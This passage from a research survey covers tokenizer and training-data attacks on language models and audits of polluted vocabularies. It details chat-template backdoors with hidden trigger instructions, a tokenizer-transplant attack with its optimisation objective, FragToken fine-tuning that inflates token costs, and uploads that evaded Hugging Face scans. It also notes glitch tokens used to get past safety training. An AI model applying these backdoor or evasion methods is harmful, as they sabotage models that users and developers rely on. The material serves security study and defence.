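Divyanshu warns that fine-tuned models inherit the fault. They certainly inherit the altered file, but it is less clear whether they inherit its full effect. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with a file that swaps "nine" and "ten". The tokenizer then encodes every "nine" in the new training text with the old ID for "ten", and with enough examples the model could learn the ID's new meaning. A short fine-tuning run on another subject would probably change little. Neither Divyanshu nor NVIDIA reports testing this.

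Attackers can also alter chat templates, the small programs that ship with the tokenizer and arrange a conversation into the format a model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The instruction cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90 to 15 per cent across eighteen models. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions in templates to make models misclassify text, with success rates of up to 100 per cent.

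### Why a transplanted token can change its effect

A tokenizer transplant lets an attacker compromise a model whose files they can't alter. The attacker adds a token to the donor model, and the victim copies the donor's vocabulary into the base model. As described earlier, the transplant tool rebuilds the token by applying the donor's coefficients to the base model's vectors. The attack works if the donor almost never outputs the token but the base model often does.

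To choose the next token, a model compares its current internal state, a vector *h*, with a vector for each token. The token's score is the dot product of the two, which is large when they point in the same direction. The model then turns the scores *s* into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>

A toy case with two shared tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. The internal state is *h* = (3, 0) in both models. The new token's vector is the first shared token's vector minus the second's, so its coefficients are 1 and −1.

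| | Vector in the donor | Score | Vector in the base | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shared token | (1, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | 6 |
| Second shared token | (1, −1) | 3 | (−1, 1) | −3 |
| New token | (0, 2) | 0 | (3, 0) | 9 |

In the donor model, the new token's vector is at a right angle to the internal state, and the token's probability is about 2 per cent. In the base model, the same two coefficients give a vector that points in exactly the same direction as the internal state, which raises the probability to 95 per cent. The transplant tool worked as designed when it rebuilt the token.

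Real models have thousands of shared tokens and much longer vectors, so the attacker has far more freedom to find suitable coefficients. Liu and colleagues do this by minimising

‖x̂<sub>b</sub> − μ‖² + λ‖U x<sub>d</sub>‖² + ρR

The first term pulls the rebuilt vector x̂<sub>b</sub> towards μ, the average internal state of the base model just before it chooses a token. A token with that vector scores well in almost any context. The second term keeps the donor's vector x<sub>d</sub> away from the main directions in which the donor's internal states vary (the rows of U). λ sets the balance between these two aims, and ρR regularizes the solution. This requires no network training, but the attacker has to know how the victim's tool finds its coefficients, since a tool that chose different ones would rebuild a different vector.

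### How well the transplant attack works

Liu and colleagues measured how often the planted token appeared in a model's answers. They used five small models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, each serving as donor to every other, which gave 20 donor-base pairs. For each pair they tested 256 prompts from each of three sources: general instructions, questions about a passage and school mathematics problems.

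In 10 of the 20 pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the base model's answers for one or more sources of prompts, and in no more than 5 per cent of the donor's answers for any source. When the threshold for the base was lowered to 20 per cent, 13 pairs qualified. This criterion is lenient, since the base has to reach the threshold for only one source of prompts, but seven pairs still failed to qualify even though the attacker could read the weights of both models. An attacker can, however, test pairs in advance and use only those that work.

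The donor's results on standard tests hardly changed, so someone who checked only the donor would have no reason for suspicion. The effect on the base varied widely, as three further pairs show. An automatic scorer rated the answers' coherence from 0 to 1.

| Base model | Donor | Answers with the token | The token's share of all output | Coherence after a clean transplant | Coherence after the attack |
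|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 0.778 | 0.624 |
| Ministral, 3 billion | Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 65.8% | 9.4% | 0.919 | 0.956 |
| Ministral, 3 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 96.5% | 23.5% | 0.925 | 0.832 |

The first model only repeated the planted token, which made it useless but also obviously broken. The other two still wrote readable answers, with the token scattered through them. The attacker can choose any string as the token, such as an insult that embarrasses the developer or a mark that identifies whoever copied the vocabulary. The coherence scores deserve little weight, since repeating one token still scored 0.624.

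The table also shows that a transplant can damage a model without any attack. SmolLM2 scored 0.999 before the transplant and 0.778 after a clean one. A developer might discard such a model, so the attack matters most where the clean transplant works well. Liu and colleagues list six pairs in which a clean transplant lowered the base model's accuracy by at most two percentage points on any test, and the attack made the token appear in at least 85 per cent of answers for one source of prompts.

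One donor model can be used to attack several base models. Liu and colleagues took a single copy of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and designed a separate planted row for each of 13 base models from five families. Averaged over the three sources of prompts, the token appeared in more than 99 per cent of answers from eight of the base models and more than 68 per cent from ten. It never appeared in more than 3 per cent of the donor's answers. They conclude that an attacker could prepare tokens for many popular models and wouldn't have to guess which one a victim will use.

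### Whether fine-tuning removes the planted token

The claim about fine-tuning has become more cautious. In the blog post *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, which shares its title with the first version of the paper, Liu, Yu and colleagues stated that the attack survives fine-tuning with the lightweight LoRA method. The latest version of the paper, *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, reports that this fine-tuning suppresses the token on some prompts but not others.

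Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two attacked base models, with 0.5 and 0.6 billion parameters, on each of three datasets and tested them on prompts from ten sources. The token became much rarer on prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data. When the models continued Wikipedia text, which was very different from that data, the token still appeared in more than 87 per cent of outputs. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems alone, it still appeared in an average of more than 70 per cent of outputs on other subjects. Averaging the weights with those of a clean model didn't remove the token either.

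A likely reason is that ordinary training text never contains the planted token. Each example teaches the model that the token is improbable in that kind of context, but the token's probability in other contexts changes little. If so, broader fine-tuning should work better. The paper's conclusion that LoRA is not a sufficient remedy is sound for the narrow datasets it used, but it is weak evidence about the long and varied post-training that large developers carry out. In the blog post, the researchers say they didn't test heavier retraining and don't claim that the attack survives it.

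The transplanted token is less persistent than an altered tokenizer file. A decoding attack works after the network has finished, so fine-tuning can affect it only by changing which tokens the model produces. The transplanted token depends on its vector and the model's internal states, and further training can change both.

### FragToken: more tokens from an unchanged tokenizer

Divyanshu mentions that others have altered tokenizers to make models use more tokens. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) achieved the same result by fine-tuning the weights and leaving the tokenizer unchanged. The attack exploits the fact that the same text can be tokenized in more than one way. It trains models to write ordinary text in smaller fragments than the encoder would use. The text looks normal but is more expensive to produce, because a word that normally takes one step to generate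 takes two or three.

The researchers measured this as the ratio of tokens generated to tokens the encoder would use for the same text. They first trained Llama 3.1 on answers broken into the smallest possible fragments. The ratio rose to 4.11, but average accuracy on three tests fell from 81.9 to 72.4 per cent. They then used the model's own answers as training text and rejoined some fragments, starting with those that BPE merges first. This kept the fragments closer to pieces the model had already learned.

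| Model | Average token ratio | Average accuracy before and after | Mathematics accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.46 | 81.9%, 80.4% | 84.5%, 78.5% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 1.99 | 68.7%, 75.4% | 81.7%, 78.7% |
| Falcon 3, 7 billion | 2.09 | 83.6%, 82.1% | 88.7%, 83.9% |
| Yi 1.5, 9 billion | 2.23 | 82.3%, 81.6% | 79.9%, 74.7% |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor. That fits the averages but not the mathematics test, where every model lost 3 to 6 points. OLMo's average rose only because its score on a science test jumped from 50.6 to 71.2 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers didn't produce that jump.

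In a separate test with 50 everyday requests, generation took 2.44 times as long as before, although the visible answers were 10.3 per cent shorter. The attack needs no trigger, so it slows every request, whereas attacks that rely on special prompts cost the provider less as those prompts make up a smaller share of the traffic. If the provider charges by the token, its customers may pay some of the extra cost.

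Five checks for suspicious prompts or repetitive output flagged 9 of the altered model's 50 exchanges and 11 of the original's 50. This is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because none of the checks compared the generated tokens with those the encoder produces for the same text. The researchers used that comparison to measure the attack, and a provider that records token IDs could make it too. Comparing the tokenizer file with the original, for example by its hash, would not reveal the attack because the file is genuine.

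### Access and the search for a real case

A working demonstration proves that an attack is possible for someone with the necessary access, but the conditions differ considerably between attacks. An intruder who can already write to the victim's machine, one of the cases NVIDIA considers, has many other ways to do harm, so altering the tokenizer mainly helps conceal the attack. FragToken requires the provider to have hired the attacker to fine-tune its model, and the transplant attack requires the victim to adopt the attacker's donor model.

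Publishing an altered copy of a popular model requires much less. Developers usually release their models in full precision, and volunteers convert them into the compressed GGUF files that many people run. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million such files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. Anyone who makes a conversion can change its vocabulary without breaking into anything, though other people still have to choose that copy.

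There seems to be no confirmed public case of an attacker using an altered tokenizer file or a transplanted token against real users, although a limited search can't rule one out. NVIDIA and Divyanshu describe none, and Liu and colleagues say they released no weaponised tokenizers. The closest case is a test by Fogel and colleagues, who uploaded several models with altered chat templates to Hugging Face and removed them after the platform's scans raised no warning. The test confirms that such files can reach a public repository, but it doesn't show that an attacker has uploaded one.

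The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the attacks are rare, because few operators keep the records that would expose them. These demonstrations don't show how common the attacks are, since the researchers created every altered file themselves. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare the tokenizers of many published models with those of the models they derive from. Developers also change vocabularies for legitimate reasons, so researchers would have to rule those out before counting a difference as an attack.

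## Audits of released vocabularies: unwanted tokens and their effects

Released vocabularies contain odd tokens even without tampering, such as forum usernames, casino slogans and fragments of characters. Anyone can look for them, because many developers publish the vocabulary even if they keep the training data secret. If the weights are also public, auditors can estimate how much training each token received.

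### Forum users whose names became tokens

On 2 February 2023, someone in the online thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) invited readers to get GPT-3 to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". ChatGPT, according to the thread, reliably output "distribute" instead, and an earlier model output "disperse". According to the dates in GreaterWrong's *Glitch Tokens*, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published the first of several posts on such strings three days later. Each string was a single token, and most had been in the vocabulary since GPT-2.

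In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Watkins and Rumbelow traced several of these tokens to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever larger whole numbers. The names came from a chart of the forum's most prolific members. One member, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. BPE turned "davidjl" into a token, and GPT-4 still misread it years later. When users asked GPT-4 to repeat it, the model wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

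The counters' names and other odd strings entered the vocabulary because they occurred often enough in the tokenizer's sample to pass the merge threshold. The counters weren't trying to influence a language model. *A new class of glitch tokens*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, identifies a source for almost every token in Watkins and Rumbelow's list.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

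In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo developed an automatic way to find under-trained tokens. They first decode each token to a string and re-encode it. If this gives a different ID, ordinary text can never produce the token, so they set it aside. They also set aside tokens that hold only part of a character.

The next step is to examine the weights. Many models have separate embedding tables for reading tokens and for choosing the next one. In the reading table, the row for a token that never appears in training keeps its small starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developer uses weight decay, which steadily reduces weights during training. A very short vector in this table therefore suggests that the token never appeared in training.

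Models with a single table for both purposes need another test. Every training step makes all the wrong tokens less probable, which pushes the rows of tokens that are never right in a common direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved slots, to get a reference vector *u*. They then calculate how far each token's row e<sub>i</sub> points away from it:

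C(e<sub>i</sub>, *u*) = 1 − (e<sub>i</sub> · *u*) / (‖e<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖*u*‖)

A value near 0 means that the row points the same way as the unused ones.

Finally, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2 per cent of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very probable. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 per cent. They checked the method on OLMo, an open model whose developers had counted how often each token appeared in training. The measurements from the weights followed those counts closely, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When they ran the prompts on nearly the whole vocabulary, over 90 per cent of the tokens that failed were in the suspicious 2 per cent.

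Under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a vocabulary. The number varied greatly even between models with the same tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Model | Under-trained tokens among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 1.7, 7 billion | 178 of 993 |
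| Gemma | Gemma, 7 billion | 800 of 5,117 |
| Gemma | Gemma, 2 billion | 3,161 of 5,117 |

GPT-NeoX had few glitch tokens because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same text, whereas OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer with different text. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. The same string can therefore be harmless in one model and a glitch token in another. The Gemma results suggest that the model matters too, although the paper doesn't explain that difference.

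StarCoder2 provides the most direct evidence of where such tokens come from, because its developers published the tokenizer's training data. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document that used repeated placeholder text to show how long a variable name can be in Java. Several Swiss German tokens came from another file, a list of solutions to a word game sorted by dialect. Both cases were accidents, and one repetitive file was enough in each because BPE counts every repeat within a document.

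Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many under-trained tokens, either producing a different string or repeating text. They also cite work that used glitch tokens to get around safety training. Under-trained tokens in multilingual vocabularies are often not English. *From Where Words Come* reports that most of those in CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

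### Tokens that hold part of a character

Tokens that the model has seen often can also cause errors. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Russian one and three for most Chinese characters. Byte-level BPE merges bytes without regard to where a character ends, so it can create an incomplete token, such as one that ends with the first two bytes of a three-byte character. The token becomes readable only when the next one supplies the missing byte.

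Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, tested the effect of combining two incomplete tokens in unfamiliar ways. They joined tokens whose bytes fit together but whose characters belong to different scripts, such as Hindi and Chinese, because such pairs would hardly ever appear in training text. They used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary, so that under-training couldn't explain the result. For comparison, they also paired complete tokens with a similar amount of training.

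Jang and colleagues tested up to 100 phrases per model. They asked the model to repeat each phrase using four different prompts and counted a failure only if it got all four wrong. They then repeated the test with the same text split at the character boundaries.

| Model | Incomplete tokens in the vocabulary | Failures with incomplete tokens | Failures with complete tokens | Failures after splitting at characters |
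|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1,224 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 1,222 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1,320 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1,307 | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 2,956 | 49% | 8% | 55% |

Splitting the text differently removed most of the failures in three of the models, even though the tokenizer would never produce the new split and the model had more tokens to recall. This is good evidence that the incomplete tokens caused the failures in those models. The improvement was smaller in EXAONE, and there was none in Command R. Jang and colleagues couldn't explain the exception. *GlitchPatch* (2026) takes a related approach, repairing glitch tokens by tokenizing them differently without changing the weights.

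These failures can occur without poisoned data or access to the tokenizer file. Jang and colleagues suggest that someone could choose a username that an automated moderator can't repeat, to stop it from acting against the account. The failure rates apply only to phrases that the researchers built to be confusing, so they don't show how often ordinary multilingual text causes errors. All five models are from 2024. Incomplete output is a more general problem, however. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that any byte-level tokenizer with fewer tokens than Unicode has characters must either fail on some text or allow invalid output.

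### Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Soon after OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o in May 2024, Chinese speakers noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were advertisements for gambling and pornography. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted such tokens among the "long" ones, meaning those with more than two Chinese characters.

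Deciding which tokens are polluted takes some judgement, because a phrase like "green grass" sounds innocent but is also the name of a pornographic app. Twelve native speakers, six of them with doctorates, searched Google for unclear phrases. If at least three of the first five results were pornographic or about gambling, the token went into that category. The labels therefore reflect a phrase's associations on the web as well as its literal meaning.

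They classified 773 of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens, or 46.6 per cent, as polluted. Of these, 459 concerned gambling and 219 were sexual. The rest referred to video sites or unofficial game servers, or were out-of-place phrases such as a request to leave the site's owner a message.

The percentage is high partly because the count covers only long tokens, which excludes the many everyday Chinese words that have only two characters. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so BPE can merge an entire slogan into one token if websites repeat it word for word. In a larger set of 3,920 labelled Chinese tokens, which the researchers used to train an automatic detector, 912 (23 per cent) were polluted. The 773 long tokens make up only about 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's vocabulary.

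The detector, a fine-tuned Chinese language model that also uses search results, then classified the tokens of other developers' models. The last column of the table is estimated from the other two.

| Vocabulary | Polluted long tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Long Chinese tokens, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% | 1,660 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% | 7,000 |
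| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% | 4,800 |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% | 7,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% | 10,000 |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% | 104 |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% | 104 |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% | at most 104 |

GPT-4o's vocabulary clearly stands out, but the smaller differences mean little. The detector flagged tokens such as "sex life" and "play games" in DeepSeek's vocabulary and the names of two popular video games in GLM-4's. A narrower definition of pollution would give lower counts. Most of BLOOM's 118 tokens were merely odd phrases, and none concerned gambling.

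The small number of long Chinese tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary is a simpler explanation for its zero than clean training data, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a possibility. Llama 3's developers extended the tokenizer that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, so Llama 3's vocabulary includes GPT-4's. Llama 3 has only about 104 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-4 can't have more and may have far fewer. GPT-4's tokenizer could have been trained on plenty of spam without the slogans becoming frequent enough to merge. Since GPT-4 has no polluted tokens, Llama 3's six, which include the names of two gambling brands, came from the merges that Meta added. OpenAI wasn't the only developer whose vocabulary picked up Chinese spam.

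### How the models handle polluted tokens

Zhang and colleagues asked ten OpenAI models to explain and repeat normal and polluted tokens. They used DeepSeek-V3 to check whether each explanation was correct, and required repetitions to match exactly. GPT-4 Turbo serves as a control because its older vocabulary splits the same spam phrases into several tokens.

| Model | Explaining normal tokens | Explaining polluted tokens | Repeating normal tokens | Repeating polluted tokens |
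|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

Even GPT-4 Turbo did 14 points worse on the spam phrases, so they are somewhat harder to explain in themselves. GPT-4o did 44 points worse, and this difficulty doesn't account for about 30 of those points. Repetition is the stronger test because it requires no knowledge of gambling slang and no judge. GPT-4 Turbo repeated every phrase correctly, while GPT-4o failed on almost half. The two models differ in more than their vocabularies, but one would expect under-trained tokens to cause this kind of failure.

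The models do seem to have had some training on these tokens. When asked about one spam phrase, they tended to answer with another, which suggests that such phrases appeared together in their training data. Zhang and colleagues think that the tokens appeared in pretraining but not in the later stages. They give the example of a Chinese news page from mC4, a multilingual web collection. Most of the page is ordinary news, but one gambling phrase from GPT-4o's vocabulary appears 67 times at the top and bottom. A single page can't confirm their explanation. OpenAI has since released the weights of its gpt-oss models, which use the same vocabulary, so researchers could now measure the embeddings of all 773 tokens.

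The results don't show that polluted tokens harm the models' Chinese in general. GPT-4o explained normal tokens slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo, though it repeated a few of them less well. Someone who never enters a spam phrase might not notice the problem, but it matters more for a service that processes spam, such as a moderation tool that has to quote the advertisement it removes.

Users have also reported spam appearing in the output when the request contained none. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, cite posts on OpenAI's developer forum about Codex, the company's programming tool, inserting Chinese gambling phrases while editing code. If this happens regularly, polluted tokens affect people who have nothing to do with Chinese spam. But these are individual reports, with no measured rate or established cause.

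### Estimating the amount of spam from a token's number

BPE adds frequent strings first, so a low token ID generally means that a string was common in the tokenizer's training data. Other researchers have used this property to infer data mixtures and membership. Zhang and colleagues used it to estimate the frequency of individual tokens. They trained tokenizers on public collections, counted each token and fitted a curve of the form

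F(*i*) = e<sup>*a*</sup> *i*<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *i* is the token ID, F(*i*) the estimated frequency, and *b* a negative number, so frequency falls as the ID rises. They fitted one curve through the middle of the points and two more as upper and lower bounds. To estimate how much of the Chinese text belongs to a category of pollution, they multiply each token's frequency by its length in bytes, S(*i*), and compare the totals:

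share = Σ<sub>polluted</sub> F(*i*)S(*i*) / Σ<sub>Chinese</sub> F(*i*)S(*i*)

Curves from one collection usually predicted token frequencies in another. In most tests, more than 96 per cent of the polluted tokens had a true frequency between the predicted bounds. Dolma was the only exception, at 60 to 69 per cent. The high percentages are less impressive because the researchers had drawn the bounds wide enough to include nearly all the points.

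In a more informative check, Zhang and colleagues trained a tokenizer on a random part of mC4 and estimated from its token IDs that 3.13 per cent of the Chinese text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14 per cent, so the estimate was too high by almost half, though of the right order of magnitude. Estimates for individual categories were less reliable. In their 2026 audit, Zhang, Tang and colleagues put mC4's pollution at 25.41 per cent, but they counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so that figure isn't comparable with the earlier estimate.

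The researchers then applied the method to GPT-4o, using the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress. Her name has the ID 185,946, and three fragments of it are also tokens. The curve put the name's share of the text at 0.000085 per cent. On web pages that mention her, the name makes up only a small part of the text, about 0.017 per cent by the paper's figures. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of the text that comes from such pages:

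0.000085% / 0.017% ≈ 0.5%

To test this estimate, they mixed such pages into the Pile, a large and mostly English collection, at 0.5 per cent and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, within 2.4 per cent of its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and the fragments were also close to their GPT-4o positions. Larger or smaller shares of these pages gave clearly different results.

The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the researchers had derived their curves from the Pile and three other collections, so a test on the Pile was likely to agree with them. A token's position also depends on the rest of the text used to train the tokenizer, and if the estimate of Hayase and colleagues is right, GPT-4o's tokenizer was trained on much more multilingual text than the Pile.

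The paper is also inconsistent about what the 0.5 per cent is a share of. The abstract describes it as a share of GPT-4o's training data, and the introduction as a share of the Chinese training data. The formula divides by Chinese text, but the experiment added the pages to a whole collection. If Chinese made up a twentieth of the training data, 0.5 per cent of the total would be 10 per cent of the Chinese text. OpenAI hasn't published the data, so nobody outside the company can tell which reading is closer.

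The paper also claims that the name occurs about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello", which has the ID 188,633. The two IDs differ by only 1.4 per cent. With the exponent that Tong and colleagues measured on other tokenizers, the frequencies would differ by about 4 per cent. The factor of 2.6 apparently comes from the weighting by length, since the name is 15 bytes long and the greeting 6. It would still be remarkable if the name were about as common as the greeting.

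Despite these problems, the Pile experiment shows that ordinary spam is enough to put a phrase into a production-size vocabulary. It isn't evidence that anyone intended this. Gambling and pornography sites repeat phrases to attract visitors, and they get no obvious benefit from a place in OpenAI's vocabulary.

A deliberate attacker would probably need much less text than the spammers produced, because an attacker could repeat the name far more densely than real websites do, if the filters let such pages through. At 0.5 per cent of the mixture, the name itself was less than a millionth of the text. In an 800-gigabyte collection, about the size of the Pile, that would be roughly 45,000 copies, or less than a megabyte.

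### Newer vocabularies and other languages

No published audit seems to have counted spam tokens in a vocabulary first released in 2026, although a limited search could have missed one. Zhang and colleagues covered only Chinese. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean model, compared candidate tokenizers and found that adding crawled web text tended to increase the number of toxic or biased tokens, so the developers left crawled text out of the final tokenizer's training data. The Korean result supports the idea that unwanted tokens come from unfiltered web text in any language.

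*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) proposes an audit that needs only a model's weights and tokenizer. It takes the table the model uses to choose its next token and splits it into its main directions with a standard method, singular value decomposition. It then lists the tokens that score highest in each direction. In Qwen2.5, several directions contained vocabulary that Miyashita considered too offensive to print, both before and after post-training. A separate score identified a well-known Chinese glitch token in gpt-oss.

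The lists are harder to interpret than Miyashita suggests. In Gemma 2, the most tightly clustered tokens were English words with the old long *s*, which he takes as a sign that historical documents strongly influenced the model. But Land and Bartolo found that many under-trained tokens in the first Gemma models contained the same letter, and that under-trained tokens point in a common direction. The cluster could therefore consist of words that rarely appeared in the training data. Miyashita also examined only 20 tokens in each of 30 directions, at most 600 of gpt-oss's 201,088 tokens, so his method can't measure how polluted a vocabulary is.

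The most recent audit, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), examined only the 256 tokens that stand for single bytes, in four open models including Qwen3.8 and MiniMax-M3.1. Thirteen byte values can't occur in valid UTF-8, and in all four models the embeddings of exactly these thirteen were still at their starting values, apart from any weight decay. The other bytes used to build non-English characters were well trained. The thirteen are harmless because valid text never produces them, but the result confirms that embedding length still reveals unused tokens in current models. Length is only a rough guide to frequency, since the relationship doesn't hold for very common tokens.

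The same audit measured how often three tokenizers have to spell out characters byte by byte because the vocabulary has no token for them.

| Language of the web text | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1 | MiniCPM5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.033% |
| Chinese | 0.44% | 0.79% | 2.16% |
| Hebrew | 0.22% | 12.3% | 43.9% |
| Armenian | 9.84% | 81.5% | 90.7% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

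The percentages are shares of all tokens in the text. Armenian and Amharic have almost no tokens of their own in MiniMax's and MiniCPM5's vocabularies, so planted strings have little to displace. Displacement is a greater risk for languages that have some tokens of their own, but mostly near the end of the merge list. This differs from the theory section, where planted strings seemed most likely to harm small languages by displacing their words.

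## Observational studies of polluted multilingual web data

A tokenizer's vocabulary shows which strings were frequent in its training text, but little else about that text. To learn more, researchers read samples of public collections, search them for known material, or question trained chatbots. Much of the bad text they have found got there by accident, but some comes from governments, and at least one network of websites seems to publish mainly for machines to read.

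### Mislabelled and unusable text

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked 205 single-language samples from five public collections. Their 51 volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages, read up to 100 lines per sample and marked each line as acceptable, in the wrong language or not language at all. In translated sentence pairs, they also marked wrong translations.

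| Collection | Languages checked | Acceptable lines, all languages counted equally | Acceptable lines, weighted by the language's size | Languages with less than half acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (sentence pairs) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (sentence pairs) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (sentence pairs from Wikipedia) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR (plain text) | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
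| mC4 (plain text) | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The weighted figures are higher because the worst text is in the smallest languages. A developer who read random lines from all of mC4 would find few problems, but in the average mC4 language, 16 per cent of the lines were in the wrong language and 11 per cent weren't language at all. Fifteen of the 205 samples contained no acceptable lines.

These rates are rough because only one person rated each line and, with 100 lines, a measured 50 per cent could be between 40 and 60. Kreutzer and colleagues also concentrated on the smallest languages, so averages that weight languages equally don't describe every language in a collection. But they told the volunteers to be lenient, so the true quality may be lower.

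One study found that volunteers could spot most faults in web data for languages they didn't speak, sometimes in two minutes. This is encouraging for catching accidental damage, but it wouldn't help much against deliberate poisoning, because the volunteers accepted any proper sentence in the right language, whether or not it was true.

Newer collections have better filters. CulturaX, for example, covers 167 languages and combines and cleans several versions of mC4 and OSCAR. It remains unclear how much this has helped the small languages. Penedo and colleagues measured the contamination left in FineWeb2 with automatic word lists rather than human readers, so their figure can't be compared with these rates.

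### Machine-translated pages

Text in the right language may still be machine-translated. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) examined sentences that appear on the web in many languages. Software probably produced these translations, given their poor quality. In less common languages, such text dominates the translated material and makes up a large fraction of all web text in those languages. The originals tend to be low-quality English pages.

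A model trained on machine-translated text learns the software's mistakes as if native speakers had made them. Bulk translation might also help an attacker, since a claim on the kind of English page that site owners translate this way could reach many small languages without further effort. Thompson and colleagues raise concerns about training on such data but don't describe anyone exploiting it.

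Many small languages depend on Wikipedia for training text, so a few editors who paste uncorrected machine translations into a small Wikipedia could supply a large part of that language's training data. In the average WikiMatrix language, about 68 per cent of the pairs had both sentences in the right languages but were not translations of each other. This suggests a fault in the software that paired the sentences rather than in the articles, so the low WikiMatrix figures are not evidence that editors have done this.

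### State-scripted news in Chinese training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX for text that the Chinese government had written or selected. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

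The comparison counts sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the similarity of two documents is

*s* = *m* / √(*n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *m* is the number of sequences the two documents share, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of sequences in each. The researchers counted a match when *s* was at least 0.2. Two documents of equal length match if they share a fifth of their sequences. A web page that contains a whole article can also match if it is up to 25 times as long as the article.

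About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Among those that mention football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording reached CulturaX through other pages.

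The Chinese state presumably wrote these articles for Chinese readers, so this is not poisoning in the usual sense. Waight and colleagues say the mechanism is similar to data poisoning but doesn't require intent. They also think they have undercounted, because their two sets cover only part of what the state directs.

To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news matched by topic and date, and a third on ordinary Chinese documents from CulturaX. All three then received the same English post-training. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China and compared its answers with the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, the new answer should be more favourable about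 half the time.

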